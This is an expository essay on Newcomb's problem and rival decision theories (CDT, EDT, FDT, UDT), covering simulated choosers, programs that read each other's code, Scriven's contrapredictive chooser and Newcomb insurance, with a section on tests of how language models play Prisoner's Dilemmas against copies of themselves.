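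Aaronson adapts a similar puzzle from Nick Bostrom, with copies in place of awakenings. An experimenter tosses a coin while someone lies unconscious in a white room. On tails she wakes him. On heads she makes a thousand copies of him and wakes each in an identical white room. Many people say that whoever wakes should still think heads and tails equally likely. In a second version, 999 of the thousand rooms are blue, and he wakes in a white one. If he thought heads and tails equally likely before he noticed the colour, he should now think tails about a thousand times more likely than heads. Many people find this as hard to accept as odds of 1000 to 1 on heads in the first version, but nobody can consistently give even odds in both.

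For the coin-tossing predictor, "halfers" give tails a probability of 1/2 and divide it equally between the original and the simulation, so the chance of being the simulation is 1/4. "Thirders" count three equally likely situations (the original after heads, the original after tails, and the simulation after tails), so they put that chance at 1/3. Under CDT, one-boxing is then better by $249,250 for a halfer and by about $332,667 for a thirder.

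With smaller prizes, a halfer and a thirder who both follow CDT can disagree. Let L be the large prize and S the small one. The halfer takes one box if L is more than 3S, and the thirder does so if L is more than 2S. Someone choosing a policy in advance would compare 0.75L for one-boxing with 0.25L + S for two-boxing, so she would also take one box if L is more than 2S. If the prizes are $2,500 and $1,000, the thirder takes one box, as she would have planned, while the halfer takes both and earns $250 less on average.

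### Which predictors can pass for simulations

The agreement between thirding and advance planning is one case of a general result. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that when all the other decision-makers are exact copies of the chooser, a CDT follower with thirder beliefs would have no reason to abandon the best advance policy. Cooper and colleagues ask how far this result extends to predictors, twins and other things whose behaviour depends on the chooser's policy without copying it exactly.

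They describe each dependence by a function F. If the chooser takes some act with probability p, the predictor or twin does the corresponding thing with probability F(p). The dependence can pass for a set of simulations if running the chooser a fixed number of times and applying a rule to the results would reproduce F. They prove that this is possible exactly when F is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients in terms of the probabilities of the chooser's acts. The function F(p) = 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking only one box, fails this test. The predictor must never put in the million when p = 0 and must always put it in when p = 1/2. But a chooser with p = 1/2 will sometimes happen to take both boxes in all of the runs, and the predictor then can't tell her from someone with p = 0.

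Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. The police wake Theodora twice, with a drug in between to erase her memory, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will do so on each awakening with probability

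F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora acts as if she ran three simulations of her sister on each awakening, then followed the majority five times out of six and did the opposite otherwise. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one original, so a thirder Dorothea gives herself a 1/7 chance of being the original. The best policy she could choose in advance is to cooperate with probability 0.88, which is worth about 2.19 to her. Under CDT, once she expects to do this, she has no reason to change.

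But she also has no reason to change if she expects always to defect, which is worth 2.08, or to cooperate with probability 0.36, which is worth 1.68 and is the worst policy. The theorem explains this in terms of the rate at which a policy's advance value changes as the chooser begins to shift towards some act. With these beliefs, a policy is acceptable under CDT exactly when that rate is zero or negative for every act. The best policy always meets this condition, but others can too, just as the ground is level at the bottom of a valley as well as at the top of a hill. So CDT permits the best policy but doesn't always lead the chooser to it. Causal theorists may also object that "best in advance" here has its EDT meaning, which counts a policy as good if adopting it would be good news. If a predictor relied only on DNA, ordinary CDT would recommend two-boxing even to someone planning from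 the day after birth.

Cooper and colleagues extend the result beyond polynomials. If F is continuous, enough imaginary simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes, and some sequence of CDT policies for the approximate problems converges on the best advance policies. If F is also differentiable, Dorothea needs no simulations, because she can set her credence that she is Theodora according to how strongly Theodora's behaviour responds to small changes in Dorothea's.

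The method breaks down when F jumps. For example, a predictor might read the chooser's exact value of p and put in the million only if p is at least one half. Her best policy is then to take one box exactly half the time, which is worth $1,000,500. But no fixed number of simulated runs can reliably distinguish one half from every value of p below it. Cooper and colleagues prove that for at least one discontinuous problem, no reasonable beliefs about who one might be make the best advance policy acceptable under CDT. By "reasonable" they mean that the chooser gives some credence to being each exact copy of her that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise. They also show that the results depend on each copy randomising independently. Nozick's rule about coin tosses also makes F jump, because the chance of the million drops from one to zero as soon as the chooser has any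 chance of taking both boxes.

Even where the mathematics works, the beliefs it requires can be hard to accept. If Dorothea and Theodora wear shoes of different colours, Dorothea can look down to see who she is, but to cooperate under CDT she must still give some credence to being her sister. Cooper and colleagues defend this by suggesting that a chooser should identify with whatever behaves as she does, even if nobody has simulated her. The same reasoning would apply to Neal's statistician. A predictor that is right 77 per cent of the time behaves like one that simulates the chooser in 54 per cent of cases and tosses a coin in the rest, so a thirder should give a probability of about 0.35 to being a simulation. But the statistician has only a questionnaire and a table of rates, and a chooser who knows this knows that nobody has simulated her, so she has no such reason to leave the $1,000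 behind.

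## Programs that read each other's code

A computer program is much easier to forecast than a person, since anyone who has its code and its input can run it. Suppose that the chooser is a deterministic program, which always returns the same output for the same input, and that the predictor has a copy of the code. Newcomb's problem then fits into a few lines:

```
function world():
    forecast = chooser(problem)      # the predictor runs the code
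    if forecast is "one box":  opaque = 1,000,000
    else:                      opaque = 0

    act = chooser(problem)           # the chooser acts
    if act is "one box":  return opaque
    else:                 return opaque + 1,000
```

The forecast and the act are outputs of the same function on the same input, so they must match. Only two of the usual four payoffs can occur, $1,000,000 and $1,000. The other two, $1,001,000 and nothing, would require `chooser` to return different answers for the same input. The answers can differ if the inputs do. For example, a program that read the date from the computer's clock could return one answer on Monday, when the predictor ran it, and another on Tuesday.

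The predictor could prove what the code returns without running it, much as a person can tell that a program for doubling whole numbers will never print 7. The halting problem shows that no method of analysis works for every program, but the predictor only has to analyze the choosers it meets.

A programmer who knows that her program will end up in `world` should make it return "one box". Followers of CDT agree, because the code she writes is an ordinary cause of both the forecast and the act. The disagreement is about a program that has to work out the answer for itself after the predictor has filled the box.

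### Choosing the output of a function

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), under which a program should reason as though it were choosing the output of its decision function everywhere that function runs, including in a predictor's copy. *Functional Decision Theory* compares the chooser and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both compute 6288 + 1048, both show 7336, so someone who has seen one display can be nearly certain of the other. A program that takes one box in effect settles the result of the calculation, and the predictor's copy gets the same result.

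The difference from CDT is in what the chooser imagines changing:

CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(act = a))

FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(F(x) = a))

Here V is the payoff, F is the chooser's decision function and x is its input. The expression do(X = a) means setting X to a and updating whatever depends on X, with everything else unchanged. Under CDT, changing the act does not change the chance of the million. Under FDT, changing F(x) also changes the forecast, so if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

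This dependence isn't physical causation. If an engineer flipped a bit during the second run, the act would change but the contents of the box would not, so the act fails the same interventionist test as the choice of Schmidt's player. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and say that no signal passes from the act to the forecast. When two systems compute the same function, both depend on that function, which Yudkowsky and Soares call "subjunctive dependence". For example, two civilisations that had never been in contact could build calculators that agreed on every sum, because both computed the same function. But if two calculators both happened to be pink, their colours would not depend on each other or on any function both calculators computed.

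FDT also differs from the argument that a chooser might be the simulation, which requires a simulation that the chooser could mistake for herself. FDT recommends one box even to a chooser who is certain she is the original. According to *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, the predictor needn't simulate the whole chooser as long as it reasons accurately about her decision algorithm. A predictor that proves a theorem about the chooser's code creates no simulated chooser, but a chooser who follows FDT still takes one box.

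EDT and FDT give the same figures for Newcomb's problem, but they disagree when an act is a sign of something that no copy of the chooser's reasoning affects. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) describes a program that trades shares and assigns a 0.4 per cent probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who has the program's code finds out whether the scandal is real. She sends a message asking for $100 million if either there is no scandal and she predicts that the program will pay, or there is a scandal and she predicts that it won't. The message explains all this.

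Once the message arrives, paying is proof that there is no scandal, so a follower of EDT pays $100 million to avoid the news of losing $150 million. A program that pays gets the message whenever there is no scandal, and loses $100.2 million on average. A program that refuses loses $0.6 million on average, because it loses money only when the scandal is real. Followers of FDT and CDT refuse.

CDT does badly against a different threat. The researcher can release a virus that will cost her and the program $150 million each unless the program pays her $100 million, and she will release it only if she is confident of being paid. She already has the program's original code. The program then gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse. Under CDT, it reasons that rewriting itself can't change her forecast, which is based on the original code, and that if the virus does appear, paying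 will be $50 million cheaper than refusing. So it doesn't rewrite itself, and Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might spend up to $49 million to avoid doing so. But the original code includes the reasoning about whether to rewrite. If that reasoning had led the program to rewrite itself, she would have seen this in the code and not released the virus.

Causal theorists can reply that the program has met someone who punishes rational choosers. Some of them, including Joyce, accept that CDT may require an agent to bind itself before a forecast and to act differently after one. For human agents, this has always been roughly the state of the argument about Newcomb's problem. The position is more awkward for a programmer, who has to choose a decision procedure before she knows who will read the code.

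### What would follow if the program returned something else

Suppose that `chooser` returns "one box". To compare its options, a follower of FDT has to ask what would happen if the same code, on the same input, returned "both boxes". That is mathematically impossible, like 6288 + 1048 equalling 7000, and in ordinary logic every statement follows from an impossibility. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible, while researchers in this field call it a logical counterfactual. There is no agreed account of logical counterfactuals.

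FDT needs a diagram of what else would change if the function returned something different. Pearl worked out how to infer causal diagrams from observation and experiment, but no comparable method exists for logical ones, so Yudkowsky and Soares draw theirs by hand for each problem. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. They point out that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The example helps only partly, because those mathematicians don't know which of the two it is. A program has to consider returning a different output even after it has worked out what its output will be.

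Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be impossible. The chooser could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes both boxes, which is possible because such agents could exist. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea, in which the chooser imagines using a different decision function, but they don't think it helps. The predictor has the code of the actual function, so the chooser must also imagine the predictor forecasting as though that code behaved differently, which again requires an impossible supposition. Schwarz's version can avoid this by letting the predictor's copy differ too, but then it needs a rule for what else differs. If everything correlated with being a two-boxer differs, the theory becomes EDT.

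It is also unclear what counts as running the chooser's function. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a theory could recognise the same algorithm in another programming language or in deliberately scrambled code. Partial copies are harder still. Soares and Fallenstein describe a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The opponent does the same as the chooser 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. If the chooser's function determines the opponent's act to that extent, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the chooser should cooperate. This opponent's rule refers directly to the chooser, but most opponents would be working from a rough model of how the chooser thinks, and the theory has no rule for how much of the opponent's act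 the chooser should then treat as its own.

### Five dollars or ten

Impossible suppositions cause trouble even without predictors. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) traces the trouble to a real agent being part of the world it is trying to influence. The paper's examples are Alexei, who plays a video game, and Emmy, who lives inside her environment. Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and look for the presses that give the best result. Emmy has no such function, because her choice is itself a fact about her environment. If she understands the environment well enough, she may be able to work out what she will choose before she acts.

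Their example is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, made by a program that knows its own code and wants as much money as possible:

```
function world():
    return agent()                   # 5 or 10

function agent():
    search for proofs of "(if agent() = 5 then world() = x)
                     and  (if agent() = 10 then world() = y)"
    if a proof turns up with x > y:  return 5
    else:                            return 10
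```

The program takes the $5 if it searches for long enough, even though it seems that it must take the $10. The proof uses the logician's "if", which makes an if-then statement true whenever its first part is false. P is the statement that if the agent returns 5 the world returns 5, and if the agent returns 10 the world returns 0. The argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. The agent will find the proof, see that 5 is more than 0, and return 5.
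3. The world then returns 5, so the first half of P is true. The agent doesn't return 10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the agent's own logic can establish this.
5. Löb's theorem says that a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. So P does have a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

The program takes $5 because it has proved that taking $10 would yield nothing, and it could prove this only because it takes $5. More computation doesn't help, since the proof is valid. If the program tries short proofs first and takes whichever act looks better in the first proof it finds, it takes the $10 here. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that if someone replaces `world` with a more complicated program that does the same thing, the misleading proof may be the shortest.

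Probabilities don't solve the problem either. The probability of an outcome given an act is the probability of both divided by the probability of the act, which is 0/0 for an act the agent is sure it won't perform. An agent can avoid this by never being completely sure, since a cosmic ray could always hit its circuits, but that can lead to bad choices. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent that follows EDT can take either $1 or $100. It takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray has scrambled its decision, and it then needs a $1,000 check-up. Taking $100 is therefore a sign of losing $900 overall, so the agent keeps taking $1.

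The agent could instead force itself to try each act occasionally at random and learn from the results. This works for the two bills, as long as the agent can't tell when it is about to experiment. It works badly when something in the environment forecasts the agent's normal behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a would-be security guard interviewed by an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might pay, because no interviewer could foresee it, but an applicant with a habit of stealing wouldn't get the job. Similarly, a program that normally takes one box but takes both once in a thousand runs would get $1,001,000 on those runs, provided the predictor couldn't foresee the random draw. It would learn that two-boxing pays best and start doing it normally, which the predictor would foresee, so it would soon be getting only $1,000.

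People have no difficulty taking the $10, and Demski and Garrabrant don't expect advanced machines to have any either. They use the example to show that nobody can yet write down what people are doing when they consider an act they know they won't perform.

The programmer Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. An agent that follows it chooses a policy, meaning a rule for what to do on each possible observation, by asking what would follow if its algorithm returned that policy. Soares and Fallenstein describe a formal version that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and adopts the first policy it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. When the procedure evaluates itself, it can't be misled by a proof that it won't adopt some policy, because finding such a proof would make it adopt that policy.

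The procedure can still give wrong answers about other programs, such as one that always returns "Low" when High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. It can prove that the program doesn't return "Medium", so it can prove that returning "Medium" would be worth 3, and it may recommend Medium. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes any more sense to ask what such a program should have chosen than to ask the same of a rock with "Low" written on it.

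### A chooser that can run its predictor

Suppose the chooser is a much faster computer than the predictor and has the predictor's code. The predictor's program is fixed and finishes quickly, so the chooser can run it and learn the forecast. Whatever the forecast is, taking both boxes then yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, so the chooser takes both. The predictor can't run the chooser's program to the end, but it can foresee this with a few lines of reasoning. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the chooser gets $1,000. A slower chooser that couldn't learn the forecast might have received $1 million.

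Gary Drescher described this puzzle, called Agent Simulates Predictor, and Vladimir Slepnev modeled it formally. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* proves two results about programs that search for proofs, one in which the chooser gets the million and one in which it doesn't. The proofs use two standard sets of axioms, Peano arithmetic (PA), which is about whole numbers, and ZFC, the usual foundation for mathematics. ZFC is stronger, and can prove that whatever PA proves is true.

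In both results, the chooser searches for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then for a proof that one leads to $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It performs the first act for which it finds such a proof, and takes both boxes if it finds none. The predictor searches for a proof of what the chooser will do, and fills the box only if it proves that the chooser will take just one box.

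| Chooser searches | Predictor searches | Chooser receives |
|---|---|---|
| ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | all PA proofs | $1,000,000 |
| all PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | $1,000 |

When the chooser has the stronger axioms (ZFC, where the predictor has PA) but a limited search, it can't run the predictor to the end, but it can prove in a few steps that the predictor is reliable. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so if PA proves that the chooser takes one box, the chooser does take one box. Conversely, if the chooser takes one box, PA can prove it by writing out the chooser's whole finite run. The chooser therefore proves that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. It can't prove that any act leads to $1,001,000 unless ZFC is inconsistent. So it takes one box, and the predictor proves this and puts in the million.

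When they swap methods, the predictor's search is finite and the chooser's covers every proof in PA, including one that contains every step of the predictor's run. The chooser then takes both boxes in either case. If the box is full, it finds a proof that taking both leads to $1,001,000. If the box is empty, it finds a proof that taking both leads to $1,000 and no proof of anything better. There is a short proof in ZFC that the chooser takes both boxes either way, so the predictor finds that proof and leaves the box empty.

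*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* gets the same two results for programs that can consult oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions no computer can. The results therefore don't depend on the limits on proof length.

The chooser has in effect revealed the forecast to itself. In the earlier notation, r("one box") = "both boxes" and r("both boxes") = "both boxes", so "both boxes" is the only self-consistent forecast, and the predictor is right to make it. The chooser could get the million only if it were willing to leave the $1,000 behind even after calculating that the million was there. FDT recommends the same choice to someone who can see into both boxes.

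A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* suggests that two-boxing may be correct in the losing case. PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the chooser has no proof that the predictor's methods are reliable. This argument applies to the formal model, but not to a fast chooser that has every reason to trust the predictor and still loses the million by checking. The commenter also worries that the chooser proves that taking one box leads to nothing, and never proves that it leads to the million.

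Slepnev found a similar disadvantage in a game. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and each gets their own number in dollars if the two numbers add up to 10 or less. Otherwise both get nothing. A human plays against a program that uses UDT and can simulate her completely. She knows that the program predicts very well, but not how it works in detail, so she writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1.

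The chooser could avoid this by stopping its reasoning early. If it searches for short proofs first, finds a proof that taking one box leads to the million, and acts at once, the predictor can follow that reasoning and fill the box. But the chooser must then set a limit on its reasoning before it has identified the problem it faces, and in most problems more reasoning helps. It could instead run the predictor and ignore the result, but it would then need a general rule about which results to ignore.

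Demski and Garrabrant call the hoped-for rule "logical updatelessness". The chooser would act on the policy that seemed best before it had done the relevant mathematics, just as UDT has it act on the one that seemed best before any observations. They list this as an open problem. UDT assumes an earlier self that could foresee and weigh every possibility, and a program that hasn't yet done the mathematics can't do that.

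Another approach is to give the chooser probabilities for mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved, so that it could treat the forecast as uncertain and correlated with its own act. It can still misjudge the alternatives, since it might take its own two-boxing as evidence that the predictor's axioms are inconsistent. And if every player learns to commit before thinking, two players of Slepnev's game will both write 9 and get nothing.

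### Language models that meet their copies

In open-source game theory, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player would gain by replacing their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple example is two copies of a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The two copies get 2 each. If one player submitted something else, the other program would defect, and that player would get at most 1. Followers of CDT can submit this program, because what they submit causally affects what the other program reads. But *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that any equilibrium of the ordinary game remains an equilibrium when players submit programs, so two programs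 that always defect are also an equilibrium.

Until recently, people wrote such programs to prove theorems about them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote them in Python for games including a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program received its opponent's source code, and some models wrote programs that parsed that code and adapted to it.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested how models act when told only how closely the other player resembles them. Nine models played a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, each given a similarity score between 0 and 100 per cent, with ten trials at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With scores, six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation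 between 60 and 80 per cent.

Some models treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice as them. With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 used above, cooperating is then better when the score is above 50 per cent if a player who doesn't match defects, and above 75 per cent if that player makes the opposite choice. The models made both assumptions in their written reasoning, though the first was much more common. Their reasoning also showed that they were mostly pursuing their own payoff rather than the total for both players.

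Some models departed from this pattern. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at a similarity score of 100 per cent, and tended to reason as a follower of CDT would, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of trials at a score of 80, but in none at the highest scores. Gemini and Claude models also responded to scores that were random noise, so they were reacting to what the prompt told them about similarity, whether or not it reflected a real correlation. An opponent could exploit that by claiming to be similar.

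Other tests ask models about predictors. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes a test from June 2025 in which every model took one box, and a follow-up with models from early 2026 that added the smoking lesion and Sleeping Beauty. The newer models took one box, chose to smoke, and gave heads a probability of 1/3. FDT recommends one-boxing and smoking, but a follower of EDT who accepts the tickle defence for smoking but not for Newcomb's problem could also choose both. The models' training data also probably included many discussions of these puzzles.

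DTBench, a larger set of questions, tests skill and attitudes separately. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, on which guessing scores 40 per cent, and 130 about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of its model Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory (EDT).

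Attitudes are hard to measure, however. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* gives an example of a question that may mislead, about whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that a training program will make an agent behave more as CDT prescribes. Opus 4.7 said no all four times. This counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could easily say the same.

Training can also change a model's answers about decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The experiment used reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens whatever earns a high score as a model practises a task. After practising Prisoner's Dilemmas against its twin, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory, in 1,000 samples. A likely reason is that a model picks its words partly at random,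 so two copies sometimes act differently, and the one that defects then scores higher. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT 100 times out of 100.

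## A chooser who tries to outguess a hidden forecast

A program that runs its predictor's code learns the forecast without anyone telling it. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Scriven (1965) argued that a person with enough information and computing power could do the same, and could then make the forecast false. He had been thinking about published forecasts that defeat themselves, such as an election poll that leads people to change their votes, and noticed that a forecast can defeat itself without being published. If an insurance agent reads a driver's record and refuses to insure him, the driver can tell that the agent expects another accident, and may take more care as a result.

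### Computing the forecast and doing something else

Scriven called people "contrapredictive" if proving a predictor wrong matters more to them than which option they end up with. Let vᵢ be what option i is worth to someone when the predictor has forecast it, and let u be the extra value of a surprise. The person is contrapredictive if

u > max vᵢ − min vᵢ

so that even the worst option, taken by surprise, beats the best one taken as expected. Scriven thought this was common in card games, business, love and war.

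Suppose the predictor works from a body of information that includes laws and methods as well as data. The chooser knows this information and can work out what it implies before she has to choose. If it implied that she would take a particular option, she would find this out and take another, so the information would have implied something false. Scriven concluded that the information either contains an error or implies no forecast of her choice.

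Keeping a forecast secret usually protects it, but secrecy doesn't help against a chooser who knows what the predictor knows and wants to prove the predictor wrong, because the predictor never arrives at a true forecast. A third person watching them both might foresee what the chooser does, unless she also knows what this observer knows and wants to prove the observer wrong too. Even then, with only two options, she can be sure of defying only one of the two predictors.

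Scriven thought his argument was compatible with determinism, since something causes the choice and an observer could find out afterwards what it was. He rejected only the idea that determinism means predictability in principle. Rummens and Cuypers think he still went too far, because he confused what the information implies with what a predictor can deduce from it. Complete information about an earlier moment of a deterministic universe does imply the choice, but whatever forecast a predictor inside the universe makes, the chooser will calculate it too and choose something else.

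She can contradict the forecast without being shown it, by working it out from the same earlier facts that produced it. The forecast and her choice then have a common cause, as they do with Neal's statistician, but here that cause makes them disagree. She couldn't do this to an external predictor, because its forecast has no physical causes for her to trace. She could work out that forecast only by working out her own act, and she can't do the opposite of what she does.

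### Who finishes first

David Lewis (who later proposed small miracles) and Richardson replied the next year in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. They pointed out that Scriven's argument requires both the predictor and the chooser to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the chooser will do, including her attempt to reproduce the forecast, and the chooser has to reproduce all of that, so the more one of them calculates, the more the other has to. Scriven assumed that some pair of computing budgets would let both finish. Lewis and Richardson called this the Compatibility Premise and saw no reason to believe it.

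Without the premise that both the predictor and the chooser can finish their calculations, one of them always runs out of time. If the predictor finishes and the chooser doesn't, she never learns the forecast and it comes true. If the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess. Some people reply to Scriven that the predictor should make a forecast and then reverse it. Lewis and Richardson thought this missed the generality of his argument, since a chooser who can finish will reproduce the last version however many times the predictor reverses it.

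Lewis and Richardson granted that for any given predictor there could be a chooser who outguesses it, and that for any given chooser there could be a predictor who forecasts her correctly. Scriven wanted a stronger result, a single chooser whom no possible predictor could forecast. He could get it by supposing that she may calculate for as long as she needs before choosing. But if the predictor may do the same, neither would ever stop calculating, and Lewis and Richardson didn't accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

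In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good also treated the matter as a question of who computes faster. Rummens and Cuypers describe the race he and others seem to have had in mind. The predictor makes a second, secret forecast that allows for the chooser's reaction to the first. If the chooser gets hold of the second, the predictor needs a third, and so on until she has to act. They answer that a forecast has to exist at a definite time t1, some time before the act at t2. Otherwise a very fast predictor could win without really forecasting, just by waiting until the chooser had no time left to react. After t1 the predictor can't revise the forecast, and the chooser has until t2 to respond.

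This settles the matter if she can read the forecast, but if it is hidden, she has to compute it. Suppose the predictor ran a trillion steps a second for the hour before t1, and her computer runs a million steps a second. Repeating the calculation would take her a million hours. The predictor can't calculate further after a fixed deadline, so she has only one finished calculation to reproduce, but she still needs a fast enough computer to do it. Lewis and Richardson's main point still holds in this form, since no chooser with a finite computer could outguess every predictor.

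In Newcomb's problem, the predictor must finish its forecast by the time it fills the box, so the chooser needs information more than speed. To outguess Neal's statistician, she would need its table of rates and the random number it drew for her. To outguess Schmidt's dwarfs, she would need measurements that no human instrument can make. Unlike Scriven's chooser, she wants the money and doesn't care about proving anyone wrong. If she worked out the forecast and the predictor had foreseen this, she would end up with $1,000, like the fast program in Agent Simulates Predictor.

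### Inferring the forecast from one's own leaning

A chooser may be able to infer the forecast without any of this computing, because she can observe some of what the predictor measured. Pruss (2025), in *An instability in Newcomb one-boxing*, imagines someone who knows that she has the character of a one-boxer. Since the predictor is reliable, she can conclude that the million is there, so she should obviously take both boxes. She expects to take only one, but people often expect to do something irrational. Someone who knows she has a two-boxer's character should also take both. Pruss infers that principles recommending one-boxing are unstable, because people who discover that they are firmly committed to such principles have a reason to break them.

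This is right if her character tells her everything the predictor knew. Her case is then like that of the student who knew what Cassandra had asked, and followers of EDT would also take both boxes. But if she knows her character only roughly, taking both boxes is evidence that she misjudged it and the predictor didn't. A follower of EDT can then take one box and know that she is the sort of person who does.

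In other problems the chooser's inclination counts against whatever she is inclined to do. The standard example is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced to the debate and which Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, retells. A man meets Death in the market at Damascus. Death looks surprised and mentions that they have an appointment tomorrow. Death's book already names the city, and it has never been wrong. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. If living is worth 100 to him and dying is worth 0, CDT gives

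U(stay) = 100 × P(the book names Aleppo)

U(flee) = 100 × P(the book names Damascus)

Death's surprise suggests that the appointment is in Aleppo, so the man decides to stay in Damascus. But the book is always right, so his decision to stay is evidence that it names Damascus, and he should flee to Aleppo. Deciding to flee then makes Damascus look safer. Solomon would let deliberation continue until there is nothing left to learn, as in Skyrms's model. It ends when the man thinks each city equally likely, which makes both options worth 50 and leaves him indifferent between them. A follower of EDT is indifferent from the start, because he expects to die in whichever city he chooses.

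### Betting on the predictor

Two-boxers like to point out that, whatever the predictor did, a one-boxer could have had another $1,000. In 2014 Ahmed designed a problem, which he called Newcomb insurance, to show that followers of CDT are open to the same complaint. The transparent box is empty. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing if it forecast two-boxing. After choosing, but before looking inside, the chooser has to bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Both bets are fair if the predictor's accuracy is 0.75. These are the total payoffs for each plan:

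| Plan | Forecast was one-boxing | Forecast was two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose that the accuracy, R, is 0.8. A chooser who thinks ahead starts with the bet. Whatever she has done about the boxes, betting "right" will be worth 0.8 × $25 − 0.2 × $75 = $5, and betting "wrong" will cost her $5 on average. So she knows that she will bet "right". Let p be her probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing. CDT then gives

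U(one box) = 125p − 75(1 − p) = 200p − 75

U(both boxes) = 25

and she takes one box if p is more than one half. Leaning towards one box makes her more confident that the predictor forecast it, and leaning towards both does the reverse, so whichever way she starts to lean, she becomes surer of it.

But she could have seen from the table, before she began, that both of the plans she might end up with are dominated. Whatever the forecast was, taking one box and betting "right" pays $50 less than taking both and betting "wrong", and taking both boxes and betting "right" pays $50 less than taking one and betting "wrong".

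Perhaps she should choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it. CDT then leaves her with the two plans that aren't dominated. One box with a bet on "wrong" is worth $75 for certain, and both boxes with the same bet are worth 200p − 25, which is more than $75 if p is above one half. But p depends on what she expects to do. If q is her probability of taking one box, then

p = Rq + (1 − R)(1 − q)

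When she is almost sure that she will take both boxes, p is close to 0.2. Taking both is then worth only about $15, so she switches to one box. Once she is almost sure that she will take one box, p is close to 0.8 and taking both seems to be worth about $135, so she switches back. This switching never happens in Newcomb's original problem, where taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever p is.

EDT has no such difficulty. With R = 0.8, it values the four plans at $85, $75, $25 and $15, in the order of the table, and recommends taking one box and betting on "right". Ahmed accepts that this plan is also dominated. He wanted to show that "you could have done better" can't be a reason to prefer CDT. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, he goes further and argues that CDT must be wrong, because its followers are guaranteed a loss in some sequences of choices.

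Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, replies that a chooser controls only the choice in front of her, so she should treat her later bet as if someone else were making it. Two players who both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone. Similarly, she can't make herself bet "wrong" while she is choosing boxes, and she can't change the boxes once she is betting. If she could settle both at once, she would face a different problem. For the problem as it stands, Schwarz recommends taking one box and betting "right", because this is the best outcome in which each choice makes sense given the other.

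This seems a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, although it makes a lot depend on a few seconds between two decisions, during which she learns nothing new and wants the same things.

### Whether an ordinary predictor could do it

Schwarz also notes that the story leaves open whether the predictor can foresee how a chooser's indecision will end. He considers both possibilities and reaches the same conclusion. For Neal, whether the problem can exist at all depends on the answer.

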